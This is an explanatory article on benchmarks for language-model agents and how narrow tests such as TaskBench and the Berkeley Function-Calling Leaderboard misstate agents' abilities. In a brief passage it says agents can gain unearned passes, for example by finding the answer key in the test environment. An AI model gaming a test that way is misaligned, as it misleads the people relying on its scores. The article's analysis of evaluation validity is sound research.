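# Task-automation benchmarks for language models and how far narrow tests overstate what the systems can do

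## What task-automation benchmarks are and what their scores are taken to show

A task-automation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to a system built on a language model, and a procedure for deciding whether the system completed each one. It tests whether the system can break a request into steps, choose the right software tools, fill in their inputs and finish the job. The score is usually a percentage, which companies print in product announcements and many readers take as an estimate of how much work the system could do without a person. Researchers have found much evidence that tests on a few tidy tasks make that estimate too high, and some that they can make it too low.

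### From a request to a finished task

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can describe how to book a trip but cannot book one. Suppose someone asks for four nights in Lisbon in March, flying from Boston, with the flight and hotel costing at most $1,500 in total. To act on this request, the model needs a harness (some papers call it a scaffold), the surrounding software that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a budget. The harness might offer functions for searching flights, searching hotels and making reservations. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given inputs, in this case the flight search with two cities and two dates. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model produces its next call.

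An agent is a language model run in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Suppose a model booking a trip finds that the cheapest flight costs $780 and the first suitable hotel costs $210 a night. Four nights bring the total to $1,620. To lower the total, the model searches again and finds a room at $165 a night, which brings it to $1,440. It then calls the reservation function twice and writes a message to the customer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces this design to work published in 2023. Toolformer showed that a model could learn when and how to call tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and ReAct interleaved written reasoning with actions and their results. Most current agents still use some version of the ReAct loop.

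Even this small errand can go wrong in several ways. The model might call a function that does not exist, swap the outbound and return dates, or pay for the flight before finding that no affordable room is left. Its closing message to the customer is also a poor guide to what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of things when the run ends. An agent can write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

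A test of an agent tests both a model and its harness. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the same model can look capable in one harness and incapable in another, because the two allow different actions and show the model different things. A headline that attributes a 60% score to the model alone is therefore incomplete.

### The four parts of a benchmark

To turn the Lisbon errand into a benchmark, a researcher needs tasks, an environment, a grader and a score. The tasks might be 200 trip requests with different cities, dates and spending limits, each with its own conditions for success. The environment is where the agent acts, such as a mock booking site with invented flights, a copy of a company's code, or a whole virtual computer.

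The grader decides whether an attempt passed. It can be code, another language model or a person. Anthropic describes the strengths and weaknesses of each. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it tends to reject good answers in an unexpected form. A model can grade open-ended work, but its grades vary from run to run and someone has to check them against human judgment. Expert reviewers set the standard for the other two but are slow and expensive.

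The score is usually the share of tasks passed. Since an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, researchers also run each task several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent with an independent 75% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. For a travel agency whose customers each expect a correct ticket, pass^3 is a better measure of consistency than the single-attempt success rate.

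Benchmarks differ most in what the grader looks at. Some grade a plan written by the model, which may be a list of steps and tool calls, as in TaskBench, or an itinerary that has to meet many conditions at once, as in TravelPlanner. The grader compares the plan with a reference or checks it against rules. Because nobody has to carry out the plan, these tests are comparatively easy to run, but they cannot show how the agent would respond to a change partway through, such as a hotel selling its last room.

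Other benchmarks grade the final state of a simulated system. In τ-bench, one model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, the agent under test handles the request, and the grader can inspect the resulting records. WebArena does something similar for websites. When a task changes data, such as placing an order, it checks that the order exists rather than relying on a confirmation page. SWE-bench gives the agent a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the repaired code. A grader that checks only the end state can accept any route to it, including one the designers did not anticipate.

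The remaining kind of benchmark grades finished work, which comes closest to what an employer pays for. In GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, models produce documents, spreadsheets and similar work from 44 occupations, and experts compare each piece with a human professional's version.

### From a score to a claim about work

If an agent passes 80% of the 200 trip requests, a travel agency may want to conclude that it can hand over 80% of its bookings. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of inference using ideas from educational testing. The psychometrician Samuel Messick held that validity is how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. Michael Kane, another testing theorist, described the route from performance to conclusion as a chain of inferences, each needing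 its own evidence.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a hypothetical headline score of 82% would not mean that an agent has 82% of the intended ability, because nobody has established how well the grading rules in the benchmarks it examines stand in for that ability. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability its publisher claims it does. The paper adds that such a score is still informative, and it declines to make up a figure for how much to lower it.

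For the travel agency, the inference can fail in three places:

- **Grading gap:** the score may exceed the agent's real success on the test's own tasks.
- **Coverage gap:** success on those tasks may exceed success on the wider range of tasks that customers bring.
- **Usefulness gap:** technical success may exceed the value of the result to whoever asked for the work.

Each gap can also run the other way, so that the score understates what the agent can do.

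A false pass, in which the grader accepts a bad attempt, creates a grading gap. If the booking test checks only that a reservation exists under the right name, a flight on the wrong day passes. Hua and colleagues found a very similar case in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. One task asks for a script that uploads a given list of users to a storage service, and six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. The researchers wrote three scripts that passed all six tests: one uploaded invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. An agent can also get an unearned pass, for instance by finding the answer key in the environment.

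The opposite error is a false fail, where the grader rejects a good attempt. An audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* attributed 16 of 150 recorded failures to the grader. Attempts can also be recorded as failures because the grader never ran. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a general-purpose agent that trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline-service tasks. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, and the system recorded those episodes, about half of the total, as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the overall difference disappeared.

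Auditors check whether a task can be solved if and only if the agent has the ability being tested (task validity), and whether the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent did the task (outcome validity). OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject working code, and others have tests so loose that they accept half-finished code. Because the first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, the number of faulty tasks alone doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low.

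Even with a perfect grader, the test tasks would still cover only part of the real work. The 200 test trips have one traveller, fixed dates and a booking site that never goes down, while real customers may have an expired passport, three children or no destination in mind beyond "somewhere warm". In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with US occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they mapped. Legal work accounts for 0.3%. They suspect that designers favour work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check.

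The conditions of a test matter as well as its subject. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks that the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026. Each task is a short request in a workspace full of emails, calendar exports, receipts and PDFs. On average, agents running on the leading models failed to complete about four tasks in ten. This shows that strong agents can still fail at many everyday tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cluttered workspaces, because the tasks themselves also differ from those on tidier tests.

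Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, widens the coverage gap too, because a remembered answer doesn't help with a new problem. Scores can also understate what an agent can do, because designers often pick hard tasks on purpose. Anthropic advises teams measuring capability to start with tasks their agent struggles with and to expect a low pass rate. An agent that passes 30% of such tasks may pass most of the ordinary requests users give it.

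The usefulness gap concerns what the customer gets. A trip can meet every stated condition and still involve two layovers and a 5 a.m. departure. Hua and colleagues distinguish requirements stated in the task from those that come from the surrounding workplace. A benchmark is faulty if its grader ignores a stated requirement. It may be sound if it leaves out a workplace requirement, such as a grants office's need for a sign-off and an archived copy, but its score then doesn't cover that part of the job.

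A high benchmark rank does not guarantee that a model is useful, even among the newest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the people who needed the work judged the results.

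The usefulness of a success rate depends on whether someone checks the output. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that 90% accuracy may suit an agent that assists a person but be inadequate for one that works alone. A success rate also hides how serious the failures are, because it counts an answer in the wrong format the same as a deleted production database.

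Work that fails a test can still be useful. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. More commonly, a draft that a strict grader rejects may need only ten minutes of correction and still save its reader a morning of work.

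### Who relies on the scores

Software buyers are the largest audience for benchmark scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the people who use evaluation reports. Salivio (2026), in *Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof*, reports a survey of 450 senior technology buyers by the Hoffman Agency, a communications firm. In the survey, 37% said performance benchmarks raise their confidence in a supplier, slightly fewer than the 41% who named customer case studies. 78% said many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare.

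*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it, unaware that the benchmark's publisher has since rejected it as a measure of the strongest models. Fortune (2025) lists the usual consequences of such a choice: wasted budgets, tools that do not fit the business and errors specific to its field. A buyer who trusts a score that is too low also loses money, by paying people to do work an agent could have done.

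Forecasters use series of scores to estimate when agents will be able to do a given kind of work. One popular series tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the research organisation METR that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a test overstates the horizon by a constant factor r, and the horizon doubles every T months, then a forecast based on the trend will be T × log₂(r) months too early. With seven-month doubling, a fourfold overstatement makes the forecast 14 months too early, an error that would be acceptable for many purposes. If the overstatement grows from year to year, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests, the slope of the trend is also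 wrong, and the error is larger for forecasts further into the future.

AI laboratories use benchmark scores to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. OpenAI says that its evaluations inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. If a score overstates a dangerous ability, it can lead a laboratory to restrict a model unnecessarily. Safety teams have particular reason to worry about tests that wrongly mark a model as failing, because the laboratory can then release a dangerous ability with too little protection.

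Before releasing Claude Opus 5, the company Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive because the campaign's targets were simulated people and because the test appeared saturated, with scores too near the maximum to tell strong models apart.

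## Tests that grade a written plan: TaskBench and function-calling suites

A benchmark that grades a written plan does not have the agent carry it out. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) contains 17,331 requests, each with an answer key that a program compares with the model's plan. It scores each of three stages of task automation: breaking the request into steps, choosing and linking the tools, and filling in the inputs. *TaskBench* appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, and researchers still use its data.

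Function-calling suites apply the same idea to individual tool calls. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard first graded calls as text and has since moved towards running them, so its history shows what changes when a test grades more than the written plan.

### From a tool graph to a request

Shen and colleagues wanted requests whose correct plan they already knew, so they started from the plan. They first drew a tool graph, G = (T, D), where T is the set of tools and D is the set of dependencies between pairs of tools. Each tool is a node, and each dependency is an arrow, or edge, joining two tools that can follow one another.

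TaskBench has one graph of tools for each of three domains. The Hugging Face graph, named after a company that hosts AI models, has 23 tools, such as translation and object detection, and 225 edges. The multimedia graph has 40 tools, such as file downloaders and video editors, and 449 edges. In both graphs, an edge means that one tool's output is the right type of input for the next. For instance, speech recognition produces text, so a translation tool can follow it.

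The daily-life graph has 40 services for activities such as shopping and travel, and an edge means only that one service can come after another. Its 1,560 edges (40 × 39) link every service to every other, so the graph allows the services in any order. The services are also imaginary. The researchers wrote documentation for them, but there is no working code.

A program then samples a piece of a graph with at most ten tools. The piece can be a single tool, a chain of tools that run one after another, or a branching graph, in which a tool may need results from several others or pass its own to several. The researchers sampled these shapes in the ratio 3:7:8.

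In the next step, called back-instruct, OpenAI's GPT-4 receives the sampled piece and writes a request that would need those tools. It also writes the steps and a complete plan with every input filled in, and this plan becomes the answer key. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a picture made from a music file, merged with a photo and coloured to match a third image. The user then wants any text in the result extracted. GPT-4 is instructed to make each request practical and self-contained, and to use each tool only once.

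About 62% of the generated requests passed the quality checks. GPT-4 reviewed its own output in the role of a strict teacher, which removed 23% on average. A rule-based check removed another 15% by comparing the tools and links in the answer key with the sampled graph. Human experts then revised and filtered the data. The final counts for the three domains are 7,546, 5,584 and 4,320. They total 17,450, slightly more than the total stated in the paper.

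Few branching plans remain in the final data. In the multimedia domain, 3,642 of the 8,904 generated requests (41%) had branching plans. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents*, count 565 among the 5,584 requests that remained (10%). The rest need one tool or a straight chain. Some mismatches between the sampled graph and the answer key are also easy to find. In the music example, which Shen and colleagues present as a success, the graph has five tools and the key has four.

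### How the grader scores a plan

Most of TaskBench's scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of items in the model's plan that also appear in the answer key, and recall is the share of items in the key that also appear in the plan. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2m / (p + k) when the plan has p items, the key has k, and m items match. The F1 scores differ in what counts as an item.

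| Stage | Metric | What the grader compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 | Single words, or pairs of adjacent words, in the step descriptions | 2m / (p + k) |
| Steps | ROUGE-L | The longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed | 2L / (p + k), where L is its length and p and k count words |
| Tools | Node F1 | Names of tools | 2m / (p + k) |
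| Tools | Edge F1 | Linked pairs of tools, with direction | 2m / (p + k) |
| Tools | Normalized edit distance | The order of tools in a chain | Edits needed ÷ length of the longer chain (lower is better) |
| Inputs | Parameter-name F1 | Pairs of tool and parameter name | 2m / (p + k) |
| Inputs | Name-and-value F1 | Triples of tool, parameter name and value | 2m / (p + k) |

ROUGE and edit distance have several variants, and the table gives the usual ones.

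Suppose the Lisbon traveller's plan needs a flight tool, which takes an origin, a destination and a date, and a hotel tool, which takes a city, an arrival date and a number of nights. The model gets everything right except the hotel's arrival date, which it gives as 10 April instead of 10 March. Node F1, edge F1 and parameter-name F1 are all a perfect 1. Five of the six values match, so name-and-value F1 is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6), or 0.83, even though the traveller would arrive without a hotel booking.

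The same mistake in a plan with 20 parameters would score 0.95, so a longer plan can fail with a better score. An average score also hides how many tasks succeed. If every plan has six parameters, an average of 0.83 could mean that each plan has one wrong value and no task succeeds, or that five plans in six are perfect and the sixth has every value wrong, in which case 83% of tasks succeed. Salesforce, which worked with an audio version of the Berkeley test, gives a similar example from business software. If a system mishears an employer identification number, the call fails even though the rest of the transcription looks right. Exact matching can also be too strict. A model that writes "Lisbon, Portugal" where the key has "Lisbon" loses as much as one that books the wrong month.

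Suppose a user asks for a short English audio version of a French article. The plan in the key is to translate the article, summarize the translation and turn the summary into speech. A plan to summarize the article first and then translate the summary also works, and leaves less text to translate. Its node F1 is 1 because it uses the same tools. But its edge F1 is 0 because its links are summary → translation and translation → speech, and neither matches the key's links, translation → summary and summary → speech. Correcting the order takes two edits in a chain of three, which gives an edit distance of 0.67.

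A real TaskBench request, which Shen and colleagues list among their faulty ones, has a similar problem. The user wants to find articles about climate change, analyse their sentiment and translate those that are not in English. The answer key puts sentiment analysis first and feeds its result into the translator. A model that sensibly translated the articles before analysing them would get an edge F1 of 0.

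### The scores of 2023 and since

GPT-4 led the original results in most categories. Its overall scores, multiplied by 100 as in the paper, were:

| Domain | ROUGE-L | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Parameter-name F1 | Name-and-value F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 47.2 | 81.5 | 54.7 | 77.3 | 60.9 |
| Multimedia | 56.2 | 90.9 | 69.3 | 87.1 | 72.3 |
| Daily life | 82.2 | 96.9 | 80.5 | 97.0 | 71.1 |

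Models chose tools more accurately than they linked them, and named parameters more accurately than they gave the expected values. Weaker models fell much further behind on links than on tool choice. On Hugging Face tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a node F1 (tool choice) of 69.5 and an edge F1 (links) of 33.4, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had 48.5 and 7.3.

Whole plans matched the key much less often than their parts did. Shen and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 reproduced every tool and every link in the key, using 6,281 requests, the same number as in the multimedia set after its automatic checks. GPT-4 did so for 96% of one-tool requests, 60% of those with three tools, 42% with five and 25% with eight. The rate was 31% with ten tools, but there were only 64 such requests. Their figures imply a rate of about 53% across all requests with two or more tools. GPT-4's node F1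 on multimedia chains and branching plans was around 90. Treating that score as the share of correct plans would greatly overstate GPT-4's performance, even judged by TaskBench's own key and without checking parameters.

Some of the other scores depend more on format than on planning. CodeLlama-13b, a small model trained on code, beat GPT-4 on ROUGE-1 for daily-life requests, 89.9 to 85.1, but chose tools less accurately, with a node F1 of 87.7 against 96.9. When the researchers put two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ROUGE-L on daily-life requests rose from 49 to 89, while its node F1 rose from 86 to 96. The examples probably taught it little about planning, but they showed it how steps are worded in the answer key. Without them, the test understated what the model could do.

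GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored oddly low on daily-life requests that need only one service, with a node F1 of 52 compared with 91 on chains. The model may have tended to add unneeded tools, which lowers F1 more in short plans. Adding two unneeded tools to a one-tool plan reduces F1 to 2 × 1 / (3 + 1), or 0.5, while adding two to a five-tool plan reduces it only to 0.83. Extra steps matter in real use, where they could mean booking a taxi the user didn't request, but adding them is a different problem from failing to recognise the right service.

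GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answer keys, and a model is likely to repeat its own phrasing and ordering of steps. CodeLlama's ROUGE scores show that any such advantage did not always decide the ranking. The paper has no comparison with keys that people wrote from scratch.

These results describe models from 2023. Recent studies mostly use TaskBench to compare planning methods, often with old models. In October 2026 Zhao and colleagues added requests with loops, such as checking a result and correcting it, and requests in which separate branches merge. Their main experiments used versions of CodeLlama and Vicuna from 2023. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network to find weak points in a plan, which a language model then repaired. This improved on the best existing method's scores by a relative 2% for individual steps, 9% for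 links and 16% for whole plans. It seems that little room was left to improve the choice of tools, and more to improve how they fit together. Neither study ranks the leading models of 2026, so neither shows how close those models are to a perfect TaskBench score.

### What the grader cannot see

TaskBench never runs a tool, so a plan that sends a file to a broken web address scores the same as one that sends it to a working address. The model also never receives an error message that it could act on. An agent that picks the wrong flight tool may notice the error and choose another, but a plan with the same mistake loses points. Even a flawless plan can fail when carried out. A plan score can therefore underestimate or overestimate what the same model would do with working tools.

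*E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, is designed so that a model can't solve a task without interacting with an environment. The environment is a fictional software product with a database of linked records, and some of the information each task requires is hidden. The model has to look up the missing information, combine several calls and change the records, and a program checks the result. A model couldn't write the full plan in advance because it wouldn't yet know the values to put in it.

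The single answer key mainly makes scores too low. It is unclear how often models lose points for good alternatives, but the TaskBench paper offers some evidence. Shen and colleagues examined 50 random predictions from each of three models. For GPT-4 they found no missing tools, two faulty dependencies and three faulty parameters, so at most five of the 50 plans were bad. Yet GPT-4's plans failed to match the key exactly on a third of multimedia requests, even ignoring parameters. If the reviewers judged whether plans would work, rather than whether they matched the key, many of those mismatches were harmless. The samples may come from different domains, so the comparison is only suggestive.

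A benchmark can allow for alternative plans by having a model grade them. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) puts plans that are correct but differ from the reference in a separate category. In a check of graders, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5) reached 93% to 96% agreement on 54 such cases, about as good as their 90% to 98% on 213 standard correct cases. These results are encouraging, but 54 cases are few, and because the figures cover only correct plans, they don't measure how well the models reject plans that merely sound right.

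Writing requests to fit a chosen set of tools, by contrast, tends to make the test too easy. GPT-4 is given the tools before it writes the request, so it tends to include a phrase for each, often in the order in which they run. A model under test can then get much of the plan right by matching phrases to the tool list. One request that Shen and colleagues classify as impractical is to analyse the sentiment of a sentence about a training video, expand the sentence, find the video's address and change its speed. The four tools it requires are still easy to identify from the wording.

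*ASPERA* (2025), which introduces a simulated environment for testing assistants, makes the same criticism of requests built from tool graphs. It considers requests based on branching graphs more natural than ToolBench's, because the tools share inputs and depend on each other's results. But it argues that requests based on long chains are unnatural and hardly more difficult than several separate calls. TaskBench has far more chains than branching plans.

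TaskBench also requires every request to be self-contained, whereas real users often leave out details that the agent has to ask for. Someone planning a trip may say "somewhere warm in March" without giving a budget, but a TaskBench request would include it. TaskBench also doesn't allow a plan to use the same tool twice, so no plan can compare two hotels by calling the same search tool for each.

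Test designers can fix some of this while keeping the tool graph. *MCP-Bench* (2025) also derives its tasks from chains in which one tool's output feeds the next, but its tools come from real servers. Each task is generated in structured form, then rewritten as a vaguer, more natural business request, so that the agent has to work out which tools it needs. The benchmark has 104 tasks, 48 of which require two or three servers. TaskBench has 17,331 tasks, and the difference gives some idea of how much more work a realistic test takes.

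### The evidence from human ratings

Shen and colleagues defend their test partly with ratings from human experts. Three experts rated 50 random TaskBench samples on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.89 for how natural the requests were, 4.01 for their complexity and 3.66 for how well the plan fulfilled the request. Requests that GPT-4 wrote after choosing freely from the full list of tools averaged only 2.18 for naturalness and 2.01 for complexity. Requests written from a back-instruct prompt without the links scored in between, at 3.44 for naturalness and 3.27 for complexity.

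These ratings are good evidence that sampling from a graph produces better requests than letting GPT-4 pick the tools. They are weaker evidence on whether the answer keys are right. The graph did not make the plans fit the requests noticeably better, since the three methods scored 3.66, 3.62 and 3.64 on that measure. The experts also did not compare the samples with requests from real users, which would be the obvious way to check whether the test resembles the work people want done.

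A separate review found faults in 18 of 148 random samples, or 12%, so the true rate is plausibly between 8% and 18%. Some requests lacked necessary details or made no sense, and some answer keys had wrong values or links. A perfect model would lose points on many of these, which makes differences between high scores hard to interpret. A score of 97 rather than 95 on this test is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

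The other defence is that TaskBench ranks models much as people do. The paper reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.89 and an average Spearman's ρ of 0.78. Both measure agreement between two rankings, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order. Spearman's ρ is based on how far each model moves between the rankings. Spearman's ρ is usually the larger of the two when rankings agree this well, so the paper may have swapped the labels, but agreement is strong either way.

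A benchmark can rank agents in the right order and still overstate how often they succeed. If three agents finish 10%, 20% and 30% of real tasks and a benchmark gives them 70, 80 and 90, both correlation coefficients would be a perfect 1, even though each score is 60 points too high. The correlation therefore supports using TaskBench to choose between models with clearly different scores, at least for similar requests, but not reading a score as the share of work a model can finish.

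Separate stage scores do show where a system fails, which a pass rate does not. Of the 50 GPT-3.5 Turbo predictions that Shen and colleagues examined, two lacked a required tool, eight had faulty links and eleven had faulty parameters. A developer who saw these counts would work on parameters before adding more tools. A developer who knew only that a complete run had failed would have to read the transcript to find the cause.

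### Other tests of tool use

Earlier and contemporary benchmarks cover smaller parts of the process. MetaTool, which has 21,127 samples by Shen and colleagues' count, mainly tests whether a model can tell if a request needs a tool and, if so, which one. Testing whether a tool is needed is useful because TaskBench's requests always need one, but MetaTool does not cover how tools depend on each other.

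API-Bank goes further by actually running its tools. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes the benchmark's core as 53 tools and 264 annotated dialogues. The grader checks whether the model makes the right calls and uses ROUGE-L to compare its replies with reference replies. But a test that runs its tools can still be easy. *GATS* (2026), a paper about planning methods, found that each API-Bank example requires one correct call, and that all the methods it compared scored close to 100%. To tell the methods apart, the researchers had to create 100 tasks with dead ends and limited resources. In some of these, a wrong action uses up a resource that the agent needs later, so choosing well at each step requires looking ahead.

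ToolBench, with 12,657 samples in the same count, draws on more than 16,000 real web services, far more than TaskBench's 103 tools. It tests how well models choose tools and fill in their parameters. The services can change or go offline between two runs of the test. *TinyLLM* (2025) describes a successor, StableToolBench, that simulates the services to make results repeatable. However, simulations may leave out some of the ways real services fail.

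### The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley leaderboard has changed more than any of these. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a grader that can check calls to thousands of functions without running them. It converts each call into an abstract syntax tree, which breaks the code into the function's name and the name, type and value of each argument. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this lets the grader ignore differences in formatting and argument order while still enforcing strict types. For example, if a hotel function expects the number 4 for the nights, the grader rejects the text "4".

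A call passes or fails as a whole. The hotel booking for 10 April, which lowered the model's name-and-value F1 by one sixth in TaskBench, would score zero here. This scoring is closer to what a user experiences, at least for a single call. It doesn't show whether the model could finish a task made of many calls, where each call adds another chance of error.

The official package page for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists what each version added. Version 1 had simple calls, a choice among several functions, and parallel calls. Version 2 added functions and requests from companies and open-source users, and Version 3 added multi-turn conversations and multi-step tasks. Version 4 tests web search, the use of a memory store, and sensitivity to format changes. The project announced Version 4 in July 2025, according to a copy of its release notes in G-REPA's *Gorilla*.

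*LoopTool* (2025) reports that version 3 has 4,951 test cases, 3,951 of them still single-turn. For the other 1,000, the grader checks after each turn whether the simulated system is in the expected state, much as τ-bench does at the end of a conversation. If the task is to move a file, the file has to end up in the right folder, however the model gets it there.

The weights have also changed. According to the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, the overall score in Version 4 gives 40% to agentic tasks (web search and memory), 30% to multi-turn tasks, and 10% each to curated calls, user-contributed calls and hallucination, which includes recognising when no available function fits. A hypothetical model that scored 90% on each of the last three categories, 60% on multi-turn tasks and 50% on agentic ones would have an overall score of 27 + 18 + 20, or 65%. The same model would score about 90% on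 a test of single calls alone, so Version 1 and Version 4 scores are not directly comparable.

Gorilla states that its summary figures count any category the user did not run as zero. A team that tests only single calls and reports the overall figure would therefore make its model look much worse than it is.

In 2025 Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions in changing situations and long tasks remained open problems. Later multi-turn scores are scattered across sites that collect results. LLM Stats' *BFCL_v3_MultiTurn* lists only two models, with MiniMax M2.5 first at 76.8%, so that score doesn't show the limit of what current models can do.

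A more informative listing, Wizwand's *Agentic performance on BFCL Multi-turn V4*, breaks down results from January 2026. Qwen3-235B scored 58.5% on the basic multi-turn tasks, 47.5% when a needed function was missing and 35% when a needed parameter was missing. Four smaller systems in the listing lost 21 to 30 points when a parameter was missing. These are not the strongest models available, but the drop is consistent. TaskBench can't show it because its requests are self-contained, and a model that is good at turning complete requests into calls can be much worse at noticing that a request is incomplete.

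Newer tests of business software also involve far more actions. TaskBench's plans contain fewer than four tools on average. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that GPT-5.5 made an average of 49 tool calls per task and Claude Opus 4.8 made 35. Across all models tested, agents completed about 60% of the objectives in customer support and operations and about a third of those in finance. The tasks and models differ too much from TaskBench's to compare scores directly, but a four-call plan written before any call has run covers only a small part of what an agent does in a 49-call task.

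## Theory: why good scores on single steps need not add up to a finished task

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the job. It then finishes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of 20-step jobs. It finishes 8% of 49-step jobs, and 49 is the average number of tool calls that GPT-5.5 made per task on AutomationBench.

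Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. An agent whose flight search returns nothing may check the dates and search again. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step ends up right rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that chance is 0.99, and the agent finishes 82% of 20-step jobs.

| Steps right at the first try | Errors repaired | Steps right in the end | 20-step jobs finished |
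|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 95% | 36% |
| 95% | 80% | 99% | 82% |
| 98% | None | 98% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 82% |

Step scores can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is, and can rank two agents in the wrong order. The agent in the last row makes five times as many errors as the one above it but finishes more jobs. Stage scores for a written plan, such as TaskBench's, would rank it lower. The formula assumes that repairs come in time and take no extra resources. An agent that has paid for a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city may still fail after noticing the mistake.

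Step scores also understate progress near the top of the scale. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula without repairs to calculate that an agent with step accuracy p has probability s of finishing a job of ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to the step score but makes the feasible job ten times as long.

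Whether errors are independent matters as much as whether the agent can repair them. If the agent never errs on half of all jobs and gets each step of the other half right 90% of the time, its average step accuracy is still 95%. But it finishes 56% of 20-step jobs, compared with 36% if every step had an independent 95% chance of success, because its errors cluster in the hard jobs.

### The half-life argument

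Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. He used METR's tests of agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, each with an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not already failed, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a skilled person would need. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of h minutes (its half-life) completes a task of t minutes with probability 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

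The model predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third (0.32) as long as the one it completes half the time. METR had estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, from which the model predicts 6% at 12 hours, but they completed over 20% of the 12-hour tasks.

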